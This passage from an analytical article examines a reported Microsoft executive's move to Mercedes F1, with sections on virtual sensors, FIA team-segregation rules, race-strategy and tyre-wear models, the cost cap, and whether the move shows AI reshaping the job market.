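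The announcement describes one finished experiment, in which Mercedes used live sensor data and Azure to try out "intelligent virtual sensors" without waiting for new computers of its own. A virtual sensor is software that estimates something no physical sensor on the car is measuring. For instance, engineers might fit an extra thermometer inside a tyre during testing, train a model to predict its reading from speed, load and surface temperature, and then race without the thermometer. This saves weight and removes a part that could break off, but the model's predictions can be wrong on a track unlike those in its training data. The announcement gives neither the quantities Mercedes estimated nor the size of the errors.

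Mercedes F1's *Mercedes-AMG PETRONAS F1 Team and Microsoft Unite to Drive Innovation* (2026) is almost word for word the same text, so it shows that the team endorses the claims but adds no evidence for them. Chambers (2026), in *Microsoft to provide cloud and AI for Mercedes F1*, repeated the sensor figures in Technology Record, a magazine published with Microsoft's "support and guidance". The article also describes GitHub as a tool for designing and simulating cars, which is a little misleading because GitHub stores the code for the programs that do this.

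The number of sensors is a fact the team can verify. The announcement also promises "faster insights" and "smarter strategies", which are a sponsor's hopes until somebody measures them. Someone could measure how long an engineer takes to find every test of a given part, before and after the new system, or the share of parts with a complete history. Neither company appears to have published such figures by early December 2026. Race results can't replace them, since the partnership was in place during both Mercedes' strong start to the season and its weaker finish.

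Only one report from the season touches on how the team uses the technology, and it is about the technology's limits. According to Scott, Wolff would trust the driver even when ten million simulations point the other way. This rule is reasonable if drivers notice things the sensors miss, which would also be a reason to store their reports alongside the telemetry. The rule doesn't show how often drivers and simulations disagree or which turns out to be right.

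No source says that the partnership led to Lee's job, and Herrera does not mention the partnership. A connection is possible, because Mercedes was working closely with Microsoft in the year it apparently approached Lee. However, Lee ran a science division, and the partnership's spokesman at Microsoft was the head of its commercial business. If Lee joins, his knowledge of Microsoft's products will be useful, but it may also make him a less neutral judge of whether the team should buy more of them.

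### The barriers that must stay

Some of the barriers inside a team's wider business will be compulsory from 2027. Coop reports that the FIA's World Motor Sport Council approved a new article, "Physical and IT Segregation Between F1 Activities and Non-F1 Activities", in October 2026. It targets a suspected way around the cost cap, which counts most of a team's Formula 1 staff salaries.

Several teams have divisions, such as Mercedes' Applied Science, that sell engineering to other industries or work on projects such as yachts and bicycles. According to Noble, rivals suspected that teams were paying engineers through these divisions, outside the cap, while those engineers quietly helped with the racing car, though nobody ever proved it. The FIA closed the more obvious routes first. In 2023 it made teams account in full for any intellectual property that such a division passed to the racing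 side. Later it stopped them from splitting salaries, so an engineer on £100,000 who spends half the year on the car now counts for the full £100,000. Neither change covered engineers who officially never work on the car but sit next to someone who does.

The new rules deal with that case by separating people, rooms and computers. Formula 1 staff will work in restricted areas behind electronic locks. Both groups may use a wind tunnel or simulator, but not at the same time. They may share the canteen, but nobody may do their main work there. Neither group may access the other's IT systems, or use messaging apps or external drives to get around this restriction. The Formula 1 team may pass knowledge to the other group in limited circumstances, but may never receive any from it.

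Moving staff to or from the Formula 1 team is slow. Someone who joins the team must first spend three months working for neither side, then 12 months working only on Formula 1. Someone who leaves it needs a new contract and email address and must do no Formula 1 work for 12 months, while their salary still counts towards that year's cap.

There are also barriers between teams, which already have to keep restricted aerodynamic test data to themselves. The FIA wants stricter limits for teams with close ties. In The Race's *F1's clampdown on A/B teams revealed*, the FIA's Nikolas Tombazis described plans to separate such teams' IT systems "so they cannot share designs".

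Engine test data is sensitive for Mercedes because it supplies engines to three of its rivals. The FIA rules give an engine manufacturer 45 extra hours a year on the test bench for each customer that designs its own car parts. Unless it has special permission to deal with a safety or reliability problem, the manufacturer may use a customer's own parts, software or settings only in those hours. Some records at Brixworth could therefore contain details of McLaren's or Williams's cars. Anyone linking engine tests to Mercedes' own car data would have to leave those records out.

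### What this means for Lee

The barriers in Lee's second goal are probably those within the Formula 1 team, between aerodynamics, race engineering, the workshop and finance. Under the new rules as reported, he can work on these, but he could not extend the project to Applied Science or test a method on a yacht and then bring the results back to the car. Finance may be difficult because accountants often serve a whole company, and published reports on the rules don't explain how they treat such shared staff.

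The three-month break applies to people who move within the organisation, so Lee would presumably avoid it if he went straight from Microsoft to the racing team. If Mercedes first gave him a broader post and then moved him to Formula 1, the break could take up a quarter of a one-year contract. An advisor who kept outside clients would raise further questions, because the reports describe employees and don't mention part-time consultants.

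AI tools need the same separation as people. If one assistant could search the files of both Applied Science and the racing team, it might use a yacht engineer's note to answer a question about the front wing, passing information across the barrier without anyone sending a message. Separate search indexes would prevent this, but a model trained further on Applied Science's files could still reproduce their contents, so the racing team would need its own model as well. The team should also log the files used for each answer, since FIA inspectors will be able to examine its computers.

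## Predicting races and controlling spending

Lee's third goal is to build financial and predictive data models, but he has not said which ones. The most likely subjects are race strategy for the predictive models and the cost cap for the financial ones, but both are guesses.

### One stop or two

Once a race starts, a team can do little to its car except change the tyres. In dry weather it chooses among three types of tyre, called compounds. The soft is the fastest when new and wears out soonest, the hard is slower but lasts longer, and the medium is in between. Each driver must use at least two compounds, so everyone stops at least once.

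A simple model of one lap is

lap time = B + c + w·a + f·r + q

B is the car's lap time on new medium tyres with an almost empty tank and a clear track. The tyre compound adds c, and wear adds w for each lap of the tyres' age a. Fuel adds f for each of the r laps still to run, because the car is carrying the fuel for those laps. The time lost behind slower cars is q.

Suppose a race lasts 60 laps and B is 90 seconds. A medium tyre loses 0.08 seconds for each lap of age. A hard tyre starts 0.4 seconds slower but loses only 0.05. Each lap's fuel costs 0.05 seconds, a stop costs 22 seconds and there is no traffic. All these numbers are illustrative. The best stint lengths then give these totals in seconds:

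| | One stop | Two stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres | Medium 26 laps, hard 34 | Medium 19, hard 22, medium 19 |
| Base pace | 5,400.0 | 5,400.0 |
| Fuel | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Slower compound | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| Tyre wear | 54.1 | 38.9 |
| Pit stops | 22.0 | 44.0 |
| Total | 5,578.2 | 5,580.2 |

The one-stop plan is faster by about two seconds in a race of more than an hour and a half. If both tyre compounds wear 14% faster than expected, the two plans take the same time. If the driver who stops twice comes out behind a slower car and loses half a second a lap for four laps, the margin doubles.

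The undercut, in which a driver passes a rival by stopping first, follows from the same model. After 20 laps, a medium tyre is 1.6 seconds a lap slower than a new one, while a new hard tyre is only 0.4 seconds slower. A driver one second behind who stops a lap before the rival gains about 1.2 seconds and is just ahead once both have stopped.

### From a plan to odds

A stop costs less behind the safety car, because the other cars cover less ground while the driver is in the pit lane. Suppose it costs 12 seconds instead of 22. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance of one safety car, equally likely to appear on any of the 60 laps, so each lap has a 1% chance. The driver on the one-stop plan can use it on laps 20 to 32, and the driver on the two-stop plan on laps 14 to 24 or 36 to 46. Ignoring the small cost of moving a stop, the race can go three ways:

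| Safety car | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, or no effect on the gap | 75% | One stop wins by 2 seconds |
| Helps only the one-stop plan | 8% | One stop wins by 12 seconds |
| Helps only the two-stop plan | 17% | Two stops win by 8 seconds |

One stop is still the better choice and wins 83% of the time, but its average lead falls from 2.1 to 1.2 seconds.

A strategist can calculate the odds by hand when only one event is random. A real race also has uncertain tyre wear, slow pit stops, rain and 21 other cars, which create too many combinations to list. Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, runs the race lap by lap, records the result and repeats the process. The share of runs that a plan wins estimates its odds. If tyre wear in the example also varied from race to race with a standard deviation of 10%, the two-stop plan would win nearly 24% of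 the time instead of 17%.

The margin of error from chance is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the estimated probability and N is the number of runs. For that 24%, it is 1.3 percentage points after 1,000 runs and about 0.01 after ten million. More runs don't correct a wrong assumption. If the tyres wore 14% faster than the team believed, the two-stop plan would win about 56% of the time, but ten million simulations based on the team's assumption would still give 24%.

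### How reinforcement learning differs

Strategists usually write a few candidate plans before the race and compare them using millions of simulations. Thomas, Russo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* that this is slow and that a plan fixed in advance cannot respond to events. They instead use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The trained program can make a decision on every lap, whatever has happened so far.

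Four of the paper's nine authors worked for Mercedes and the other five for Imperial College London. The team supplied its own race simulator for the training. On each lap, the program chooses whether to stay out or stop for soft, medium or hard tyres. It knows the state of its tyres, the gaps to nearby cars, how much of the race is left and whether the safety car is out. It learns a value Q for each action a in each situation s, and adjusts it towards

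Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation on the next lap, and a′ is the best action there. The factor γ, 0.99 in this study, makes later rewards count slightly less. Over many races, the value of a good finish propagates back lap by lap to the pit stop that made it possible. The network also keeps a memory of earlier laps, so it can detect whether the car ahead is getting closer.

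The program gets nearly all of its reward at the finish, where it receives 100 times the championship points for its position. A win earns 2,500, and finishing eleventh or lower earns nothing. The program loses 1,000 for an illegal choice, such as fitting tyres it doesn't have.

Thomas and colleagues then judge the program by its average finishing position, which is a slightly different goal from scoring points. A driver who alternates between first and eleventh averages sixth and scores 12.5 points a race, while one who always finishes sixth scores 8. A program trained on points might therefore take gambles that worsen its average position.

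### What the Mercedes study found

The main test used the 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix and a car that, on pace, should have finished between fifth and sixth. Over 1,920 simulated races, the best version of the program had an average finishing position of 5.33, compared with 5.63 for strategies picked at random from those suggested on Formula 1's website and 5.86 for Mercedes' own model.

A gain of 0.3 places is probably too large to be luck over so many races, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Thomas and colleagues reported the version of the program that did best on this race, which inflates the result. They also trained and tested the program in the same simulator, so it may have learned the simulator's quirks. And the Mercedes model performed poorly in Bahrain, where it did worse than a random pick from a public list.

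A second experiment on 14 tracks gives a fuller picture. These are average finishing positions for three newly trained versions and the two comparison methods:

| Strategy | Japan | Bahrain | Abu Dhabi | All 14 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program trained on Japan | 4.45 | 9.62 | 15.75 | 8.99 |
| Program trained on Japan and Bahrain | 3.75 | 6.47 | 13.75 | 10.75 |
| Program trained on nine tracks | 4.94 | 6.45 | 11.26 | 5.88 |
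| Random pick from published strategies | 6.42 | 5.63 | 7.95 | 6.31 |
| Mercedes' own model | 6.22 | 5.86 | 7.25 | 5.39 |

Mercedes' own model did best overall. The specialist models did very well in Japan but very poorly on most tracks they had not seen. In Abu Dhabi, the version trained only on Japan typically made pit stops around lap 38 and again on laps 41 and 42, which no strategist would do. The version trained on nine tracks made more sensible decisions, but it finished 0.87 places behind the Mercedes model on those tracks and 0.21 places ahead on the other five. All three versions had the same training time, so the nine-track version had less practice on each track and might improve with more training.

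A team knows the calendar a year ahead, so it could train a specialist for each race. The Bahrain result supports that approach, but the simulator would have to simulate each race's tyres accurately.

Strategists also have to trust the program enough to act on it within seconds. Thomas and colleagues therefore trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can read, to imitate the program. They report that it matched 92.6% of the program's decisions. But a tree that always answered "stay out" would have matched 93.3%, because most decisions are to stay out. In 100 simulated races, the program called for a stop on 342 laps, and the tree agreed on both the lap and the tyre on only 45 of them. Some of the misses may be stops that the tree called a lap early or late. Even so, the tree is little use to a strategist as an explanation, because it mostly fails when the program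 calls for a stop.

King’s College London's *AI-driven race strategy could give Formula One teams competitive advantage* (2026) announced a journal version of the research in June, with models trained on all the tracks of recent seasons. The university reports that the models learned the undercut without being taught it, which is encouraging because the undercut is a real tactic that follows from the physics of worn tyres. The announcement repeats the Bahrain figures and calls 5.63 the result of the best techniques without AI, but doesn't mention that it came from choosing randomly among published strategies.

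It also acknowledges that existing simulations leave out much of the interaction between teams. A program trained against rivals who follow fixed plans won't learn that Ferrari may respond to its pit stop by stopping on the next lap. The 2025 program also doesn't control two cars at once, although a team with two drivers near the front can use one to pressure a rival and help the other.

Neither publication reports that Mercedes has used the program in a race. The 2025 paper says the industry did not use such a method live at the time. The "10 million" race-day simulations Scott mentions sound more like the Monte Carlo approach.

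### Predicting tyre wear

The one-stop plan in the example depended on tyre wear being within 14% of the forecast, so a better estimate of wear may help more than a better way to choose stops. *Explainable Time Series Prediction of Tyre Energy in Formula One Race Strategy* (Todd, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has the same four Mercedes co-authors and is about predicting tyre energy, which engineers use to estimate how fast a tyre wears. They calculate it from the forces on the tyre and the speed of the slip, as a measure of how hard the tyre is sliding against the road.

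Mercedes provided telemetry from both its cars between 2020 and 2023, which the researchers converted to ten readings a second. They trained the models on 20 race weekends, adjusted them using six more and tested them on seven. Each model used the previous ten seconds of speed, steering, braking and similar data, but no earlier tyre energies, to predict the energy in each tyre a tenth of a second later.

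The researchers compared four neural networks with linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost was the most accurate, with a typical error 39% below that of linear regression, compared with 33% below for the best neural network. Training XGBoost took up to a terabyte of memory, four times as much as the networks needed, but a Formula 1 team can afford the hardware.

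Specialising helped here as well. A network trained only on earlier races in Austria cut the error there from 6.9 to 4.8, and one for Abu Dhabi cut it from 7.2 to 5.5. The Monaco specialist did slightly worse than the general network, probably because it had just one race to learn from.

The study's models are further from being a working strategy tool than their accuracy might suggest. The study excluded wet and suspended races, when strategists most need help. Like surrogates trained on CFD, the models inherit any error in the physics calculation that produces their target. They predict a tenth of a second ahead, which doesn't show how the tyres will behave in ten laps' time. Todd and colleagues write that the models could so far be used only for analysis after a race, because they process the complete race data.

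*A State-Space Approach to Modeling Tire Degradation in Formula 1 Racing* (2025) estimates tire wear from lap times. Its state-space model treats wear as a hidden quantity that grows from lap to lap and can be measured only indirectly and with noise. Suppose the model predicts a lap of 92.0 seconds and the driver takes 92.4. The extra 0.4 seconds may come partly from wear and partly from a mistake in one corner, so the model adds only part of it to its wear estimate, then updates the estimate after the next lap.

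The advantage is that it also gives a range for the wear, which a Monte Carlo simulation needs as an input. The paper criticises deep-learning methods, including the one by Todd and colleagues, for often lacking such a range and being hard to interpret. Its own model showed only subtle differences between compounds. As an example of the stakes, the paper cites a race that Oscar Piastri was leading and on course to win, but lost because he made a second stop while Charles Leclerc stopped only once.

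### When to overrule the model

Wolff's comments in November were more about the car's set-up than pit stops. He told Yahoo Finance that long before AI, engineers and drivers argued about what the car was doing. Scott quotes him as saying, "I'm siding with the human because the human needs to drive the car". Wolff added that the driver must have confidence in the car, so the driver's preference takes priority even if the data favour another set-up.

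This makes good sense for set-up. A simulation may find a setting that makes a perfectly driven car a tenth of a second faster, but a driver who expects the rear of the car to slide will brake early and lose more time than that. The simulation probably doesn't include the effect of the driver's confidence on lap time.

Scott goes further and concludes that no simulation outranks the driver's judgement at Mercedes, but the quotations don't support that for strategy. A driver cannot see most of the race and doesn't know the rivals' tyre wear or the forecast for the next ten minutes. In Scott's own example from Singapore, Wolff and his team were working out when Antonelli should attempt a pass, so the people on the pit wall were making calculations too.

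Overruling a strategy model is sound when someone knows a relevant fact that is missing from the model's inputs. A driver may feel a vibration from a damaged tyre or see rain at one corner before any sensor detects it. Overruling is also sound when conditions are unlike anything in the model's data, as in the first races under new rules. It is harder to defend when the strategist has no extra information and merely dislikes the recommendation.

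It is often better to give the model the new information. Suppose tyres wear unusually fast in one race out of five, and a driver complains about them in 80% of those races but also in 30% of the others. After a complaint, the chance of unusual wear is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40%. That is double the usual 20%, which may be enough to change the plan, but the tyres are still more likely to be wearing normally. A team that records what its drivers say and how the tyres actually wear can estimate these percentages for each driver.

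To find out whether overriding the model helps, a team would need to record each override before knowing the result, including the model's recommendation, the choice made and the reason, because people remember successful gambles better than failed ones. After the race, analysts could simulate both choices from that lap onwards, using the safety cars, weather and tyre wear that actually occurred. This partly relies on the simulator to test its own recommendations, so they should also check its predictions against real results; events with a predicted chance of 70% should happen about 70% of the time.

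If luck typically moves the finish by three places either way and good judgement gains half a place on average, a team needs about 144 overrides before the gain is twice the margin of error. At 40 a year, that would take more than three seasons, much longer than Lee's expected contract. Measuring seconds gained instead of finishing positions would probably give an answer sooner, because a rival's crash can change a team's position regardless of how good its decision was.

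### The cost cap

The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) set the cost cap at $215 million for a calendar year with up to 24 races, or about £170 million at the FIA's fixed exchange rate. Each further race would add $1.8 million. Barretto's *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* reports that the cap is $80 million higher than before. Not all of that is new spending power because, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?*, the cap was also due to include costs that used to be exempt, such as some capital investments.

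A top team still spends well beyond the cap, because the FIA leaves out many costs:

- drivers' pay and travel, and the pay and travel of the three other people who earn the most
- marketing, property, and human resources, finance and legal work
- engines, up to a maximum price
- flights and hotels for races and tests
- staff bonuses tied to the final championship position, up to 20% of fixed pay or $14.5 million for the champions, whichever is lower

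A team that overspends by less than 2%, or $4.3 million at the 2026 limit, commits a minor breach. It is normally fined and may also lose points, get less aerodynamic testing or have a lower cap in later years. A team that overspends by 2% or more must pay a fine and lose constructors' championship points, and the FIA's panel may exclude it from the championship. Red Bull broke the cap in 2021. All ten teams complied in 2022 and 2023, according to Motor Sport Magazine.

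The timing of costs matters as well as the amount. Research and development spending counts toward the cap in the year the team does the work, but the cost of making a part counts in the year the part first goes on the car. If Mercedes designs and builds a wing in December and first runs it in March, the design cost falls under the first year's cap and the manufacturing cost under the next year's. From 2027, a team may also carry over up to $2 million of unused cap, so cautious spending will waste slightly less of it.

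The FIA lets each team deduct $3 million from its costs across 2026 and 2027 to help it fit the revised 2027 and 2028 engines into its cars. This requires a forecast, because each team had until 30 November 2026 to declare how it would divide the sum between the two years and cannot change the split afterwards. Another $3 million covers 2027 and 2028, with a deadline in November 2027, when Lee may be in the job.

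### Whether Lee's pay would count

Lee's pay would probably count towards the cap, whether Mercedes hired him as an employee or a consultant, because work on the physics of the car is a Formula 1 activity and the FIA includes fees paid to non-employees.

The exemption for finance work covers "internal financial analysis", which could describe some of Lee's models. But a cost qualifies only if the team can identify it separately without dividing up a larger sum. A single fee for physics, data, finance and regulation would therefore not qualify unless all his work is exempt. Noble reports that the FIA bans splitting salaries, which supports the same conclusion.

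The other possible exemption is for the three highest earners. Suppose the third-highest earner at Mercedes, excluding the drivers, makes $3 million. If Lee earned $1 million, all of it would count toward the cap. If he earned $4 million, he would be exempt, but the person earning $3 million would drop to fourth and their pay would count instead. Hiring Lee therefore uses cap space equal to his own pay or the current third-highest pay, whichever is lower.

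Mercedes could not avoid the cap by having Microsoft provide people or computing in exchange for space on the car. The FIA counts the goods and services in such an exchange at their market value if that is higher than the contract price.

A $1 million fee would be less than half a percent of the cap. But it would leave less money for upgrades, so the team has reason to ask how much Lee's work gains per dollar.

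### Choosing between upgrades

A forecast can put different upgrades on the same scale. An aerodynamic surrogate model might supply the likely gain, past projects show how often such gains survive on the track, and the finance department estimates the price. Suppose a team has $1.2 million of cap space left and three candidates, again with illustrative numbers:

| Upgrade | Cost | Forecast gain per lap | Expected gain per lap | Expected gain per $1 million |
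|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | $1.2 million | 60% chance of 0.12 s | 0.072 s | 0.060 s |
| Front wing | $0.6 million | 75% chance of 0.06 s | 0.045 s | 0.075 s |
| Brake ducts | $0.3 million | 90% chance of 0.02 s | 0.018 s | 0.060 s |

The front wing saves the most lap time per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for the floor. The wing and brake ducts together save 0.063 seconds, less than the floor alone. Time saved per dollar is a good first filter, but the team has to make the final choice by comparing whole packages that fit the budget.

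Delivery dates can reverse the choice again. If the floor is ready for the last six races, its expected gain totals 0.43 seconds, counting one lap per race. If the wing and ducts are ready for the last ten, their expected gain totals 0.63 seconds, which makes them the better choice, and they leave $300,000 unspent. A team in a close championship fight might still prefer the floor for its chance of a large gain, while a team with a comfortable lead would probably choose the safer wing and ducts.

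A team has to forecast how much it can spend on upgrades, because crashes and late orders can use up money in the last months of the year. Suppose a team expects to spend $20 million more by 31 December, with a standard deviation of $1.5 million. To keep the risk of breaking the cap at 5%, it must hold back about $2.5 million. If a better model halved the standard deviation, the team would need to hold back about $1.2 million, and the money released would pay for the floor.

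Forecasting spending under the cost cap doesn't need a large neural network. The cap has existed only since 2021, so there are few seasons to learn from. Mercedes would probably gain more from recording the cost of each broken wing within days than from using a more advanced algorithm.

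## Whether the move shows AI reshaping the job market

In Fortune, Herrera called Lee's planned move "further proof of how AI is reshaping the job market", even at the top of large American companies. Herrera briefly argued that the AI boom has started an "arms race for talent" and that industries outside Silicon Valley now compete for experts. Herrera gave one other example, James Smith, a computer scientist who joined the Williams Formula 1 team in June 2026.

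The caption under Lee's photograph makes a slightly different claim, that his departure from Microsoft is the proof that AI is reshaping the job market. But Lee's reasons for leaving Microsoft may differ from Mercedes's reasons for wanting him. Herrera's point about competition for experts concerns only the job offer, so the exits from Microsoft can't support it without evidence about employers like Mercedes.

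### Demand for experts and the loss of jobs

"Reshaping the job market" can also mean that AI takes over work people used to do. Lee's case is not evidence either way, because no report suggests that software now does his old job or that Microsoft abolished it to save money.

Lee's move can easily be mistaken for a sign of AI reshaping the job market because Microsoft was shrinking at the time. *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) reported on 26 October that the company was offering buyouts to about 60,000 of its 223,000 employees. A spokesperson pointed to similar offers at other big technology companies, which 3% to 5% of staff accepted. At that rate, 1,800 to 3,000 people would leave Microsoft. The company had also cut about 4,800 jobs in July and more than 15,000 in 2025.

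Even these cuts are poor evidence that AI is doing the work of the people who left. Herrera describes Microsoft as cutting costs while spending heavily on data centres, with capital expenditure of $41 billion in the quarter to June alone. Most of the recent cuts fell on Xbox, its games business, which was already struggling. Microsoft can reduce its payroll to help pay for chips well before AI can do the work of the employees it cuts.

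The October buyout doesn't explain Lee's exit either. He had announced his departure almost four weeks earlier, and the buyout was open only to employees at or below the vice president level.

### James Smith's route to Williams

Smith co-founded a start-up between leaving DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and moving to motor racing. According to the announcement that Williams F1 (2026) published on 2 June, he spent ten years at Google and DeepMind before co-founding the start-up, Human Native AI, which worked on data and AI. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, bought the start-up earlier in 2026. It isn't clear whether Smith worked for Cloudflare after the sale or whether any other employer was trying to hire him.

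The announcement names only one project from his decade at Google, a data platform for the Android phone operating system. More than 3,000 engineers adopted it, and it informed decisions about performance on three billion devices. This experience is impressive, but it has more to do with organising data than with AI research. It would suit Lee's second goal at Mercedes, connecting data across departments, better than most of Lee's own record does.

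Smith is Williams F1's chief information officer, a post that usually covers an organisation's computer systems and data. The team doesn't list his duties. Smith says he wants to help it "use AI pragmatically", and team principal James Vowles says the use of data and AI throughout a team is the sport's latest battleground.

*Williams F1 team hires AI and data expert* describes the post as newly created, which would make it a closer parallel to Lee's. The post is probably not new, because Graeme Hackland held the same title at Williams some years ago. The team may have left it empty for a while or changed what it involves. Hiring Smith, who came from Google and an AI start-up, still suggests that Williams wants more AI knowledge among its leaders, and to that extent his move supports Fortune's claim.

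By Lee's account, Mercedes created a new job for an AI expert, which is the best evidence in the story for Fortune's claim. The team could have hired a senior computer scientist into an existing post, so creating a new one suggests a need it didn't have before or hadn't noticed. But one advisor on a one-year contract is also a cheap experiment for a team of Mercedes' size, and it might not replace him when the contract ends.

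### Where racing teams find senior staff

Herrera names nobody else who has moved from an AI company to a racing team, and both moves in the article are recent. Formula 1 teams also still recruit from one another. Cadillac, the newest team, hired technical leaders from Red Bull and Ferrari in September 2026, as well as staff from Mercedes, according to Formula 1's *Cadillac recruit technical leaders from Red Bull and Ferrari*.

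Williams did the same in the year it hired Smith. Autosport names four recruits:

- Piers Thynne, from McLaren
- Claire Simpson, an aerodynamics group leader at Mercedes, to run aerodynamic development
- Fred Judd, who was in charge of engineering for the power units Mercedes supplies to other teams, to lead performance optimisation
- Steve Booth, chief engineer of Alpine's 2026 car, to lead vehicle engineering

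Including Smith, that makes five senior recruits, four of them from rivals. The list doesn't cover all of Williams' hiring, but it gives some idea of what the team lacked. Simpson and Booth know how to make a Formula 1 car faster, which they could not have learned at Google.

Two of the four came from Mercedes. The loss of an aerodynamics group leader is less newsworthy than the arrival of an AI advisor, but it could easily affect the team's next car as much.

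Teams can also develop AI expertise without recruiting from AI companies. Four Mercedes employees co-wrote the papers on race strategy and tyres with Imperial College London. The first versions appeared in early 2025, more than a year before Lee's interview. The team therefore had people who could work with machine-learning researchers well before it created his job.

### The figures the claim needs

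Lee and Smith can illustrate a trend, but two people are too few to establish one. Testing Fortune's claim about the job market would require knowing how many AI specialists leave technology companies each year, what share of them go to other industries, and what those employers pay for comparable work. Herrera gives none of these figures, and neither Lee's pay nor Smith's is public.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the specialists who left technology companies in 2022 went to other industries, and 8% did in 2026. That rise would be a real shift, but a researcher would need to follow about 540 departing specialists from each year for it to be twice its standard error, a common rough test of whether a difference is more than chance.

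The researcher would also have to decide who counts as an AI specialist. A search by job title could miss both men, since Smith is a chief information officer and Lee was president of a science division. Pay is even harder to compare. Technology companies often pay senior people partly in shares, so a racing team could match Lee's Microsoft salary and still offer him much less.

News coverage is a bad substitute for such a count because it favours unusual moves. Fortune ran an exclusive on a Microsoft president joining a Formula 1 team, which it would not do for an AI engineer joining an insurance company. Reporters could therefore miss a large shift in ordinary jobs or make a few unusual moves look like a large shift.

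Trade press lists of departures have the same bias towards prominent people, but they record where some of them went. CRN's *25 Big Microsoft Executive Departures So Far In 2025* (2025) includes John Aisien, a security executive who left for the software company ServiceNow, and Peter Kyriacou, who left the devices business for Amazon. Both stayed in technology, and neither had AI in his job title.

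The other 2026 departures that Herrera lists don't support Fortune's case much either. Phil Spencer and Rajesh Jha retired, while Frank Shaw and Ryan Roslansky had not named a new employer when they announced they were leaving. Of the five, only Lee had said he was joining an employer outside the technology industry.

### Getting AI from a partner

A team that wants AI can sign a partnership with a company that sells it instead of hiring an expert. Neto reported for Reuters in May 2026 that the research firm Ampere Analysis had counted eight new AI partnerships in Formula 1 within six months.

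Such partners supply different things to five of Mercedes' rivals. Williams F1 (2026) and Audi gave details of their partnerships in announcements. Sportcal, Arm and Neto cover Aston Martin's, and Neto also covers those of McLaren and Red Bull.

| Team | Partner | What the partner supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Anthropic | Claude, a language model, for race strategy, car development and operations |
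| Aston Martin | Cohere | North, a platform for AI agents and search across the team |
| Aston Martin | Cognition | AI for software engineering |
| Aston Martin | Arm | A computing platform for AI |
| Aston Martin | CoreWeave | Cloud infrastructure |
| Audi | Perk | Automation of operational tasks |
| McLaren | Google | Gemini, a generative AI tool |
| Red Bull | Oracle | Software and AI agents that propose decisions to staff |

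Mercedes added Meta as a partner in October 2025, according to the team's *Meta AI Joins as Official Team Partner* (2025), and Microsoft three months later.

"AI partner" is a loose label that covers both Claude, which is meant to help Williams' engineers and strategists with the car and the races, and Perk, which handles routine work around Audi's team. The descriptions also come from companies with a product to sell or a sponsor to please. Peter Kenyon, an advisor to Williams' board, told Neto that the deal with Anthropic was "much more than a sticker on a car", but gave no measure of what it had achieved.

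These deals also involve sponsorship, so they are not simply purchases. Neto cites an estimate by SponsorUnited, which tracks sponsorship, that technology was the largest spending category for Formula 1 teams in 2025, at $769 million, up 41% in a year. This is almost certainly money that technology companies paid to the teams, because Neto gives the figure alongside total team sponsorship of $2.54 billion, of which it would be about 30%. The Next Web's *AI is now an F1 sponsor, a strategist, and a tech director* instead treats it as spending by the teams.

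A partnership is therefore weak evidence that a team values AI, because the AI company may be paying for the publicity. A salary is better evidence, because if Mercedes pays Lee itself, it spends money and probably uses some of its cost cap, which it is unlikely to do just for appearances. In this respect, one new job supports Fortune's claim better than several new partnerships with AI companies.

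Partnerships can still meet some of the demand for experts. Kenyon described Anthropic working with Williams' own technical staff to look for uses of Claude. Anthropic's employees can share their knowledge with a racing team this way without changing employer, so a count of job moves would not include them.

The partnerships may also create work for someone like Lee. Mercedes now has AI from at least two large companies, and its engineers have to decide which tools to trust with which problems. A supplier's staff are badly placed to advise them on that. Williams seems to have wanted both a supplier and an independent adviser, since it signed with Anthropic in February and hired Smith in June.

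### The other departures from Microsoft

Herrera also describes Lee's move as part of a "wave of departures" from Microsoft, as chief executive Satya Nadella refocuses the company on selling AI to businesses and through the cloud. This suggests that Lee may have left more because of changes at Microsoft than because of demand from racing.

Spencer, who ran the games business, retired early in the year after 38 years at the company. Sarah Bond, who had been expected to succeed him, left at the same time, according to Engadget's *Another longtime Microsoft executive is retiring*. Jha oversaw Windows, Office and Teams. In a memo that Microsoft (2026) published on 12 March, he wrote that he was retiring after more than 35 years and that he and Nadella had been working on the succession for some time. Four executives would take over and report directly to Nadella.

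Roslansky was one of the four, and he announced his exit less than seven months later. He said the next phase of the job would require him to be at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond "full time, every day" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*). His family lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, and his youngest daughter had just started high school. Microsoft divided the executives who reported to him between two leaders of its Copilot business, which makes the company's AI assistant.

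Shaw, the head of communications, had worked with Microsoft for nearly 30 years, first at an outside agency. Herrera (2026) reported on 11 September in *Microsoft head of communications Frank Shaw leaving after nearly 30 years* that Shaw wanted to try new ventures but had not chosen one. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft shakes up communications as Nadella makes a push* that, less than two weeks later, Microsoft moved communications from its marketing group to its president, Brad Smith.

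These reasons come mostly from farewell messages, in which executives rarely complain about their employer. They deserve some weight, especially when they are as specific as Roslansky's, but they don't rule out private disagreements. CRN's list for 2025 has 25 exits, so 2026 was not the first year with many.

The reorganisation is well documented. In March, Nadella brought the Copilot teams together under Jacob Andreou, who was 33 and had joined the company the year before. AI was clearly changing who held power at Microsoft. This supports a version of Fortune's claim, but not the one Herrera argues for, because the change came from a technology company rearranging its own leaders, not from another industry luring them away.

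Lee's work had also become less central to Microsoft's plans. He stopped running Microsoft Research in March, the same month as the Copilot reorganisation, and his new post at Microsoft began with biomedical research. Herrera notes that Microsoft has lately focused Copilot more on business use than on general or medical use. That might have discouraged Lee, whose best-known recent work was in medicine, but he described the new post as a chance to do more technical work. The timing makes a connection between his exit and the reorganisation possible but doesn't establish one, and neither Lee nor Microsoft has linked the two.

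### A long career and an old interest in cars

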